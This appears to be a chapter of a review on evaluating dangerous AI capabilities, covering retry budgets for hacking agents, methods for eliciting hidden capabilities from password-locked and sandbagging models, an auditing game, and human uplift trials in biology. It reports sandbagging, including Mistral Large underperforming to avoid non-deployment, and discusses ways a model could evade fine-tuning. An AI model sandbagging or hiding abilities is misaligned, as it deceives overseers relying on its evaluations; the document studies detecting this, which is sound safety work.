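*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker gains from repeated attempts only if they can recognise success and try again. Recognising success is often easy in hacking, because a working exploit gives access to the system.

How often an attacker can retry depends on the target. An attacker can examine a program on their own computer, or guess at a stolen password hash, as often as they like. But a login page may lock the account after a few failures, and a network may block the attacker's address. When retries are limited in this way, the relevant score is the success rate of a single attempt, even if that attempt can use many tokens. The attacker may still be able to build a copy of the target and practise on it first.

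Oracle feedback is often unrealistic outside hacking. McFadyen and colleagues consider it most realistic where a program or a formal proof can check the answer, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. Checking a single laboratory protocol may take an experiment, so a reference procedure for a biology test should submit one answer, or generate several and choose one without oracle feedback.

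### One long run or ten short ones

A plain agent can also use the same budget in different ways. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with the whole budget to ten independent runs with a tenth of it each, scored by pass@10.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs, same total | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 0.2 million tokens |
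| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 0.02 million tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |

The percentages are for the tested limits in the earlier table. (HealthBench gives partial credit, so the team counted any answer above the median score as a success.)

Suppose a new method scores 55% on Humanity's Last Exam with 5 million tokens and oracle feedback. It beats a single long run of a plain agent by 13 points but loses by 6 points to ten short runs of the same agent. A strong reference should divide the budget in whichever way scores better on the tuning tasks.

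On programming tasks and FrontierMath, short runs help only near the limit, presumably because the agent needs many steps to make progress. The best way to split the budget also depends on the model. The three newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run, and on all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget. These patterns are only suggestive because they come from six models and, for FrontierMath, 12 tasks.

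### Five ways to spend eight GPU-hours

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, asked how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent with a fixed amount of compute and no help from people or stronger models. The budget was 8 hours of work by one H100, a type of chip used to run large models, at a cost of less than $36. The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which anyone can download and modify. The team divided 90 InterCode-CTF tasks into 54 for development and 36 for testing, then tried five ways of improving the agent:

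- *Repeated sampling* starts the agent again after each failure.
- *More rounds* gives each attempt more steps than the usual 20.
- *Prompt refinement* also starts again, but first the model reads the failed attempt and writes advice on what to stop doing and what to try.
- *Self-training* fine-tunes the model on its own successful runs, of which there were 33 on the development tasks.
- *Workflow refinement* has the model rewrite the program that controls the agent, and keeps the version that does best on the development tasks.

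Prompt refinement had the highest score at equal cost. The announced improvement of more than 40% is relative to a baseline of 58%, so it means a score above 81%. However, the baseline agent has only one attempt, while prompt refinement has many. Plain repetition is the better reference. These are the average numbers of test tasks left unsolved:

| Procedure | Unsolved tasks (of 36) |
|---|---|
| Basic agent, one attempt | 15.1–16.2 |
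| 30 rounds, one attempt | 15.1 |
| Self-training for 5 epochs, one attempt | 16.8 |
| Workflow refinement (2 iterations), one attempt | 13.2 |
| Repeated sampling, ten attempts | 7.0 |
| Prompt refinement, ten attempts | 6.7 |

(The basic agent has two values because Wei and colleagues give two estimates from different sets of runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

Repeated sampling solves about eight more tasks than the basic agent. With equal numbers of attempts, prompt refinement solves only 0.3 more tasks than repeated sampling, or 0.8 percentage points, and its largest lead was 0.9 tasks, after five attempts. By the team's estimates, 8 GPU-hours allow at most 15 rounds of prompt refinement but up to 33 plain attempts. Repeated sampling was still solving new tasks at its tenth attempt, so the additional attempts might well make up the difference. Prompt refinement comes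 out ahead in the team's comparison by compute, but its advantage over repeated sampling seems too small to rely on with 36 tasks.

The result still matters for risk assessment. Repeated attempts are cheap and need no expertise, and they raised the score from 58% to about 81%. A test with a single attempt would therefore have badly understated what an attacker could do with this model on targets that allow retries.

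If an attacker has only one attempt, repeated sampling and prompt refinement are unavailable, and workflow refinement then has the fewest unsolved tasks in the table. The paper reports that the model self-trained for five epochs consistently beat the original on the test tasks, but the failure counts are slightly lower for the original. Self-training also used 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours. Most of that time would be needed only once, so self-training would compare better if the attacker had thousands of targets instead of 36.

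More rounds helped only slightly on harder tasks. On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions, tripling the rounds from 10 to 30 raised the average number solved in one attempt only from 2.0 to 2.5. This is consistent with AISI's rising curves, because AISI tested far more capable models with much larger budgets.

### Spending on attack and defence

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) measured budgets in dollars, which makes it easier to compare models with different prices per token. They ran a ReAct-style agent on 39 Cybench challenges and on 31 defensive questions from Splunk's Boss of the SOC. In the defensive test, the agent searches a fictional company's security logs to work out how attackers got in and what they did. Most runs had a limit of $2.10 per task, and the agent wasn't told its budget. They then replayed the recorded runs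 and counted a task as failed if the agent had spent more than $0.80 on it.

This table shows how much each model gained from being allowed to spend more than $0.80, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Gain on attack (points) | Gain on defence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) | 2.6 (0.0 to 7.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) | 6.9 (1.6 to 13.6) |
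| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.0 | 4.0 (0.0 to 9.6) |

The zero for DeepSeek v4 Pro on attack is meaningless because its original runs had a $0.75 limit, and a replay can only show the effect of a limit lower than the original.

In the defensive test, models that spent more did not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points for $28.80, while DeepSeek v4 Pro spent $71.82 and earned 77.8%. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that defence depends more on disciplined searching than on budget. That is a plausible account of the differences between models, but it gives little evidence of how much any one model would gain from a larger budget. GPT-5.5 gained more from extra spending on defence than on attack.

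The team also doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit to $4.20 in a new set of defensive runs, and its score rose by 0.9 points (−4.9 to +6.9). But total spending fell from $43.50 to $39.29, so these runs barely tested the effect of extra spending. A separate limit of 250 messages also stopped 14 of the 93 runs.

Memorised answers may also explain part of the difference in spending between models, because a model that remembers an answer can find it with less work. The defensive test has been public since 2017, and Opus 4.8 earned 50% of the points when it saw only the questions and had no tools. But memorisation can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 earned 55% without tools and still spent almost twice as much as Opus 4.8 in the full test. Claude Fable 5 earned only 15% without tools but 88% with them, and it made the fewest tool calls.

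Refusals can also make a model look cheap. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved attack challenge, $0.42, because it refused in 106 of 117 runs and those refusals cost almost nothing. It solved 9% of the challenges in these 117 runs, but 87% in later runs, after OpenAI had verified the testers' account. Other things may have changed between the two sets of runs, but the earlier result was clearly a poor measure of the model's ability.

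### When two curves cross

Suppose a team compares a new agent with a plain ReAct agent, giving both the same model, tasks and feedback. The new agent begins with a good plan and solves many tasks quickly. The plain agent is slower but keeps finding new approaches after the new agent has run out of them.

| Token budget per task | New agent | Plain agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 48% | 36% | +12 |
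| 10 million | 58% | 54% | +4 |
| 32 million | 63% | 63% | 0 |
| 100 million | 68% | 72% | −4 |

Testing only at 1 million tokens would put the new agent 12 points ahead of the plain agent, while testing only at 100 million would put it 4 points behind. Each result would be correct for its budget. The new agent is better for estimating what someone with little money could do, but the plain agent may be better for estimating the danger from a well-funded group.

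In this example the new agent's score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in budget, and the plain agent's by 18. The gain at a budget of *B* million tokens is therefore

12 − 8 log<sub>10</sub> *B*,

which is zero at about 32 million. This number is much less certain than it looks. Under the assumptions used earlier for sample sizes, 85 tasks with ten runs of each agent give a standard error of about 3.7 points for the gain, so its 95% interval extends about 7 points either way. That interval includes zero at every budget from about 4 million to about 260 million tokens. Because the curves approach each other slowly, a small error in the scores moves the crossing point a long way.

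The team could report that the new agent leads by 12 points at 1 million tokens (interval 5 to 19), that the plain agent leads by 4 points at 100 million (−3 to +11), and that the curves cross at about 32 million, with an interval from 4 million to beyond the tested range. Real curves are less regular than these, so the team would have to estimate the crossing interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks, redrawing both curves and recording where they cross. Some resamples will have no crossing within the tested range, and the report should give their share. If the original curves don't cross, the team can claim a lead only up to the largest budget it tested.

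The team should choose the budgets for its main comparison before seeing the curves. Otherwise it can pick the budget where its agent's lead happens to be largest, which is the same selection error as picking the best of many prompts. It should also publish how many tokens each run used to reach its first success, so others can redraw the curves and add their own reference.

The data needed for a controlled comparison are rarely available. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources for their seven benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token budget and 28 did not state how many answers the model could submit. Anyone who wants to compare a new reference procedure with a result from one of those sources will usually have to run the original method again.

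## Tests on models with planted hidden capabilities

A comparison with equal budgets can show that one method gets 60% out of a model and another gets 55%. It can't show whether the model could really have scored 61% or 90%. With a planted-capability model, the experimenters know the true score, so they can express a method's result as the share of the gap recovered,

(*e* − *s*) / (*h* − *s*),

where *h* is the model's score when it shows its ability, *s* is its score while it hides it, and *e* is its score after elicitation. If a model scores 70% openly, 30% while hiding and 60% after elicitation, the method has recovered three quarters of the gap.

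### Password-locked models

Most of this research uses a technique that Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues described in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained a model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers otherwise. The experimenters use the password to obtain *h* and withhold the password from whoever tests an elicitation method.

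The true ability means what some reasonable prompt could bring out. A prompt that includes a French–English dictionary would not be a reasonable test of whether a model can translate French words. The definition also excludes abilities that further training could add, so a method that trains the model can give a result above *h*.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers to separate problems. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise.

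The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weak model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On the code explanations, even good demonstrations left a large gap between the locked model's performance and its true ability. The gap disappeared when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked one had learned to imitate.

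When evaluators could check answers but had no good demonstrations, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability on programming and code explanations but did much worse on mathematics. The locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics, so it produced few correct answers to reward.

Training can also partly unlock a hidden capability by accident. Fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers slightly raised the score on two of the four tasks. Before crediting a gain to good demonstrations, experimenters should therefore run the same amount of training on poor ones as a control.

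### Noise instead of demonstrations

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that needs no demonstrations. They added random noise to a model's weights, hoping to break whatever suppresses a hidden ability before breaking the ability itself. In each test they tried about 100 noise strengths, with five random draws at each, and divided the best score by the score without noise.

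This ratio was between 1.18 and 10.3 for models that were hiding an ability, and between 1.00 and 1.14 for the same models when they were not. The ratio depends heavily on the starting score. A tenfold rise is possible only if the model starts below 10%, so the model with the largest ratio isn't necessarily the one in which noise recovered the most ability. Ratios above 1 for models that were not hiding an ability probably come mostly from the selection error described earlier, in this case from picking the best of about 500 noisy versions.

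In the most lifelike test, Mistral Large encountered a developer's note saying that the company would not deploy it if it did too well at mathematics. Nobody told it to do badly, but it solved only 20 of 30 problems, and its written reasoning mentioned the threshold. Two versions with added noise solved all 30. In a control condition, where the note said that *poor* results would prevent deployment, noise still raised the score by a factor of 1.075, or about two problems out of 30. Most of the ten-problem recovery therefore seems to come from reversing the underperformance, not from a general benefit of noise.

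Tice and colleagues did not compare noise with fine-tuning. They said no baseline was comparable because existing methods need specially written demonstrations. That difference is worth reporting, but it doesn't justify leaving out the comparison. Greenblatt and colleagues had already shown that one demonstration could be enough. Picking the best noisy version also requires a way to score answers, and an evaluator with an answer key can usually turn part of it into demonstrations. If the evaluator has only an automatic checker, reinforcement learning is the natural reference.

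### Circuit-broken models

If a model's hidden capabilities are too easy to unlock, every elicitation method looks good. Greenblatt and colleagues had warned that their models were a poor test of prompting because they had not tried to make the models resist it. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) therefore built more resistant models for *The Elicitation Game* by applying circuit breaking to password-locked models. Circuit breaking trains a model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing.

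Prompting still recovered the ability of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions. Activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it, and their results suggest that combining techniques helps.

The right reference procedure therefore depends on the task. A new method has to beat a good prompt on multiple-choice questions, but on code it may beat every prompt and still do worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

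An August 2026 preprint by Le, Tan and Williams-King, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, offers an explanation for why steering failed. They found that the accuracy of a model with a fine-tuned lock stays low until one coordinate of its internal activity gets close to its value during honest behaviour, so a moderate push in the right direction may achieve nothing. Their method moves the coordinate all the way to that value, and it recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on eleven password-locked models.

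Fine-tuning did as well, so the new method has no advantage in score. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) similarly concedes that its methods need access to the model's weights, and that anyone with that access can already fine-tune. A method that only equals fine-tuning can still be useful if it has fewer requirements. Le and colleagues located their coordinate with grade-school science questions, then used it to bring out hazardous knowledge on WMDP, so they needed no demonstrations of hazardous answers.

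### The auditing game

The experimenters in these studies knew which models were hiding something, but someone evaluating a new model doesn't know whether it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which AISI tested this harder situation. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which of them were sandbagging and on which tests.

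Two of the five were sandbaggers, both made from Llama 3.3 70B:

- *Cedar* imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on many kinds of task unless its prompt began with a string of unused symbols.
- *Oak* underperformed only on hacking tasks from InterCode-CTF. Its password was the indentation in the list of available tools. Two spaces unlocked the ability, and the usual four spaces hid it.

The rules required each sandbagger to score at least 10 points higher with its password on some evaluation, and the difference had to be significant in a paired test. The other three models were benign. The red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, and made the third by padding Llama 3.1 8B with layers that do nothing, so it looked like a bigger model.

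In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It judged one of the five models correctly and named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. Its prompts included worked examples and 16 other texts, some deliberately irrelevant, such as Bible verses. Even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised the scores of benign models, and some benign models gained more from prompting than Cedar did.

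In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. For each test, it fine-tuned a model on one successful transcript from a version of Claude. This raised Cedar's scores above those it reached with its password, and the team identified it correctly. The team still identified only two of five models correctly overall, partly because it ran out of time to try the method on hacking tasks. When the researchers tried this after the game, training on one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

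#### When elicitation overshoots

Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so by the formula above, fine-tuning recovered about 270% of the gap. Fine-tuning must have done more than remove the suppression. The demonstration may, for example, have taught Oak to use the tools better. Selection probably raised the score too, because the blue team trained for many epochs and kept the model from the epoch that scored best on the evaluation itself.

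The same training also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging. One benign model gained 10 points on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, and the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 points on part of another test. A large gain from fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model was sandbagging, although the higher score is still a valid measure of what the model can do after training. Subtracting a benign model's gain would be at best a rough correction, because benign models responded differently to the training.

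Training on one task usually unlocked Cedar on others, but failed against selective sandbagging like Oak's. Training against refusals recovered nothing from either sandbagger. The training demonstrations have to come from the task where the model is hiding its ability. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the study, adds that this may be infeasible for open-ended tasks where perfect performance is hard to demonstrate. Outside testers also often lack permission to train the model.

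### A worked case: switching off attention heads

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared a new method with more reference procedures than most of the earlier studies did. The method looks for attention heads that behave differently when the model sandbags. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in a text to another, and a large model has thousands of them.

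It works in four steps:

1. Run the model on 400 MMLU questions twice, once under honest conditions and once under sandbagging conditions, and record every head's output just before the answer.
2. For each condition, link the 25% of pairs of heads whose outputs vary together most strongly.
3. Divide the heads into groups that are closely linked in the honest condition, and find the heads that lose the most links within their own group when the model sandbags.
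4. Set the output of those heads to zero at the last position of the prompt, which is known as ablation.

A trained version starts from the ablation and then learns a small adjustment for each selected head from four correct answers.

#### References and controls

The five references cover two levels of access to the model. Two change only the text the model sees. Five-shot prompting puts five correctly answered examples before the question, and prefill starts the model's reply with a phrase that commits it to answering correctly. The other three change the weights: noise injection, full fine-tuning, and LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute and trains a small add-on. Niyigaba and colleagues tuned every method on the same 400 held-out MMLU questions, so the new measurements and the references both had tuning data separate from the test data.

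The controls test whether the choice of heads matters. The researchers switched off an equal number of random heads, random heads from the same layers as the selected ones, and random heads with similar numbers of links. On four models, switching off the selected heads recovered more performance than the average of each control. For example, Mistral-24B scored about 24% on MMLU while sandbagging, 22% with random heads switched off, and 53% with the selected heads switched off. Training the adjustments on random heads gave 55%, compared with 71% for the selected heads.

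This is good evidence that the method finds heads that matter for sandbagging. It doesn't show that the method measures ability better than a simple one. Testing that requires comparing it with the reference procedures.

#### Comparing across access levels

The table gives accuracy in percent. The first four models sandbagged because of their prompt, and their scores are for MMLU. The last four are the locked models from Hofstätter and colleagues, in versions with ("instruct") and without ("base") training to follow instructions.

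| Model | Prefill | Five-shot | Noise | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | New method (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 30.8 | 15.6 | 33.0 | 64.9 | 68.1 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.8 | 73.0 | 56.5 | 57.1 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.3 | 51.3 | 45.9 | 60.1 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.8 | 20.0 | 40.7 | 74.5 | – | 76.8 |
| Password-locked, base | 57.0 | 57.8 | 15.6 | 39.2 | 28.2 | 52.3 |
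| Password-locked, instruct | 50.3 | 51.4 | 15.5 | 21.5 | 17.8 | 51.6 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 60.8 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 55.2 | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| Circuit-broken, instruct | 25.4 | 28.1 | 0.1 | 34.0 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

Niyigaba and colleagues compare the trained method with the three references that also change the weights, and find that it leads in seven of the eight rows. But an evaluator who can change a model's weights can also write a prompt, so a method that needs more access should beat every simple procedure that needs the same access or less. By this standard, the trained method leads in five rows, one of them by only 0.3 points.

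On Qwen3-32B, five-shot prompting beats the trained method on MMLU, 73.0% to 70.3%. Simple prompts also lead by 0.2 points on WMDP and by 0.4 on ARC, a set of school science questions. On the password-locked base model, five-shot prompting leads 57.8% to 52.3%.

These differences are uncertain. The scores appear to come from about 400 questions per benchmark, so each has a standard error of about 2 points. The Qwen results are best read as a tie, but only matching a five-example prompt is a poor result for a method that needs access to thousands of attention heads. The new method's leads over the best fine-tuning on GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.3-70B are also only 1 to 2 points.

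#### Where the new method wins

The trained method succeeds most clearly on Mistral-24B, where it reaches 71.4% on MMLU and neither prompt gets above 31%. Its lead over full fine-tuning is small with four demonstrations and could be chance. The lead is 2.4 points with eight demonstrations and 4.8 with sixteen, both more than variation between training runs would explain.

A score far below chance can reveal a hidden ability before anyone has elicited it. With five-shot prompts, Mistral scored 15.6% on MMLU and 6.4% on ARC, although blind guessing gives about 25%. To score that low, it must have recognised many correct answers and avoided them. If it avoided every answer it knew and guessed at the rest, it knew roughly 74% of the answers on ARC.

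Adding the untrained ablation to five-shot prompting raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from 73.0% to 76.5%, the highest of any method in the study on this model and benchmark. Switching off random heads with the same prompt gave 74.0%, so the choice of heads accounts for about 2.5 of the 3.5 points. On Llama-3.3-70B, the same combination raised the score from 20.0% to 47.1%, still far below the score with fine-tuning.

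Combining methods doesn't always help. On Mistral-24B, ablation alone scored 53.0%, ablation with prefill 36.8%, and ablation with five-shot prompting 19.4%. Both combinations count as improvements over the prompt alone, but an evaluator would have done better to leave the prompt out. (Another test in the same study, on all 13,228 MMLU test questions, found a gain of only 12 to 18 points from ablation on this model, so the harm from adding prefill is less certain than the harm from adding five-shot prompting.)

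#### What the comparison leaves open

Fine-tuning on four demonstrations is a rather weak reference on MMLU, where Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred. With only four, results on Qwen3-32B varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points on MMLU and 32 on ARC. The reported average includes failed runs, which an evaluator with 400 tuning questions would notice and repeat. With sixteen demonstrations, full fine-tuning overtook the new method on this model's MMLU test, by 73.8% to 71.5%. Nobody tried fine-tuning on most of the 400 questions, which would be an obvious stronger reference. Still, the new method's stability is a real advantage when an evaluator has only a handful of correct answers.

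The method also needs an example of honest behaviour. In the prompted tests, this came from a prompt that told the model to answer correctly. An evaluator who has a prompt that produces honest answers could run the whole test with that prompt instead.

Niyigaba and colleagues recognise this problem for the locked models, where using the password would have defeated the purpose. They used the model's answers with prefill as a stand-in for honest behaviour. On both base models, however, prefill alone scored higher than the trained method that relied on it. The circuit-broken instruct model provides much better evidence for the method. Prefill recovered only 25.4% there, but the method used that weak signal to reach 39.2%, higher than every reference.

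### Misuse by people and sandbagging by the model

Whether fine-tuning overshoots, as it did with Oak, depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation* estimates the most that people could get out of a model by prompting, modifying or building on it. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* estimates how dangerous the model might become by itself if real use brings out behaviour that testing did not.

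For human misuse, the main question is whether the evaluators have at least as much skill, labour and access as the attackers they stand in for. Attackers who can reach a model only through a chat window can't switch off its attention heads, so the relevant measure is the model's score with the best prompt. If anyone can download the weights, attackers can also fine-tune the model, so the whole 35-point rise in Oak's score counts, whether the demonstration unlocked an old skill or taught a new one. Attackers' methods also improve, so Redwood recommends repeating these tests as better techniques appear.

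If the concern is the model itself, the score with the password is the right target, because the password stands for whatever might unlock the ability after deployment. By this measure, Oak's hidden ability accounted for 13 points. A method that adds 35 points overestimates the ability. This error is safe, but it may lead a company to restrict a model unnecessarily.

Fine-tuning works for this second purpose only if the model also sandbags on the training tasks and the training then stops the sandbagging. The first condition can fail when there are few tasks. In Redwood's example, a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. Suppose the model sandbags only on the task about colluding with other AI systems. If that task lands in the test set, training on the five training tasks might not stop the sandbagging. Oak is a planted example of this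 problem.

The second condition can also fail. A model may recognise that it didn't write the demonstrations, imitate them faithfully during training, and go back to sandbagging when it writes its own answers. Redwood suggests inserting human text into the model's own answers at irregular points, so that the model can't predict whose words come next. In reinforcement learning, a model could avoid its best strategies, so that training never rewards them.

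### Planted and natural suppression

A password lock can be a simple rule about one feature of the prompt, while sandbagging that a model develops by itself might depend on the context in complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also gave most of their models extra training in the ability before hiding it, which may have made the ability easier to recover.

They checked one part of this concern with small models that they locked from the start of training rather than after it. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations, though still only a few. Le and colleagues found a larger difference among sandbagging produced by prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each changed the model's internal activity in a different direction, so a method that relies on one of these directions may not work for the other kinds of sandbagging.

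Redwood expects fine-tuning to be less sensitive to the mechanism behind sandbagging, because stopping it is a simple change that lowers the training error regardless of how it arose. It considers success on a varied set of models with planted hidden capabilities fairly strong evidence for this argument. But experimenters can plant only capabilities they already know how to elicit, so these tests don't cover capabilities that nobody has yet managed to elicit.

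Taylor and colleagues think that natural sandbaggers could be easier to catch than the ones they tested if they plan the deception in writing, or harder if they adapt to the evaluator's methods. Of the experiments described here, only the Mistral Large experiment used a model that nobody had trained or told to underperform, but the researchers wrote the note that gave it a reason to underperform.

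The ranking of methods could also change. Noise did worse than fine-tuning on all four locked models in the table, but Tice and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes only shallow changes to a model and might fail against suppression that developed during the model's original training, which untargeted noise might still disrupt. No experiment has yet compared the two methods on such a model.

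## Trials that compare people with and without AI

Better elicitation shows what a model can do, but harm also depends on what people manage to do with it. A novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Someone with a perfect protocol may still contaminate a cell culture. Uplift trials therefore test people and the model together.

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to groups, called arms, so that the arms differ only by chance at the start. The reference arm gets ordinary resources, usually the internet, and the other arm gets the same resources plus AI. Both attempt a safe task that stands in for a harmful one, and ideally the graders don't know who had AI. Researchers report uplift as the difference or ratio between the arms' results. Uplift can be negative, which is one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026)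 avoids "uplift" as its main term.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend adding a third arm in which the AI works alone, to show whether people add anything to the model's answer. They measure uplift as the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a sign that AI has made a new kind of harm possible. But in a small trial, the lack of successes may be due to chance. If 6.6% of people can do a task without AI, there is about a 51% chance that a reference arm of ten people includes none of them.

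### Novices in a laboratory

The 6.6% comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the largest public trial of hands-on biology. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience were given 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. The tasks modelled reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the core series of tasks, participants had to keep human cells alive through three transfers, assemble two rings of DNA, and produce a virus that carries a gene for a fluorescent protein. They got no protocols and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

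The 76 people in the reference arm could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but firewalls blocked AI, including AI summaries in search results. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before random assignment.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. The team had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it, a ratio of 2.15. That ratio falls within the interval, so the trial can't rule out the relative effect it was designed to find. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had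 only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The absolute difference is more informative. Its 95% interval runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, which excludes the planned gain of nearly 22 points. So AI from mid-2025 did not enable a large share of these novices to finish in eight weeks, but it may have doubled the small share who could, which could matter if many people tried.

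Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks in the trial, including pipetting and measuring RNA. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches the earlier interval by coincidence.) This estimate uses more data than the main result, but it applies to single tasks rather than the whole sequence, and the team added the analysis because completion rates were so low. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold effect as an example of the smallest effect that matters for safety. The estimate makes an effect that large very unlikely, but both a doubling and no effect remain possible.

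Some results suggested that AI helped. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (one-sided *p* = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, a larger share of participants reached the step with AI than without it. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

The trial also showed how users can fail to benefit from a model's knowledge. In the DNA task, people with AI requested their first materials sooner than people without it, but chose the correct ones at about the same rate because the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

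Hong and colleagues acknowledge that more skilled users might have got more out of the models, and warn against treating the result as a worst case. The trial measured ordinary use after brief training, which is closer to a model test with default settings than to one with strong elicitation.

### Biology at a computer and on paper

Uplift was much larger in a study without laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked at a computer on eight sets of biology problems. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and 17% with several AI models, or about 3.4 times as high. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is a ratio of odds, not of accuracies.

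The evidence from the eight sets of problems is limited because few people took part. Ten people did all the multiple-choice and short written tests, alternating between working with and without AI according to a fixed rule. Another 47 people did the long coding and design problems, and most did only one.

On one long virology problem, the reference arm scored 58% and the AI arm 53%. Both arms had received the published paper describing the method. Zhang and colleagues think this removed the need for a literature search, where AI would have helped. An omission in the participants' instructions and some refusals by the models make the result harder to interpret, but it suggests that the materials given to a reference arm can determine whether a trial finds uplift.

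The study also tested the models alone. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best model scored 21% and the novices with AI scored 28%, although a few participants had found some of the exam questions online. A test of the model alone can therefore overestimate or underestimate what people achieve with it.

Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Some of the novices' lead may come from having more time, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study aimed to give novices ample time.

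In a third trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The comparison group used an ordinary search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Plans written with the model sometimes earned expert-level ratings for their instructions, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

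Gupta and colleagues test separately how much a model helps people write a plan from scratch and how much it helps them improve an existing one. For the first, they compare people who had the model from the start with people who didn't have it. For the second, one group wrote plans without the model and revised them with it on another day. The reference for this comparison is weak because no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement may come from the second day of work.

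The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. The three trials fit a pattern in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which finds large uplift in access to information but low and uncertain uplift across the full chain of steps to a weapon. But the trials also differ in participants, grading and time limits, so the gap between Zhang's result and Hong's doesn't measure how much harder laboratory work is.

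### Persuasion against experts

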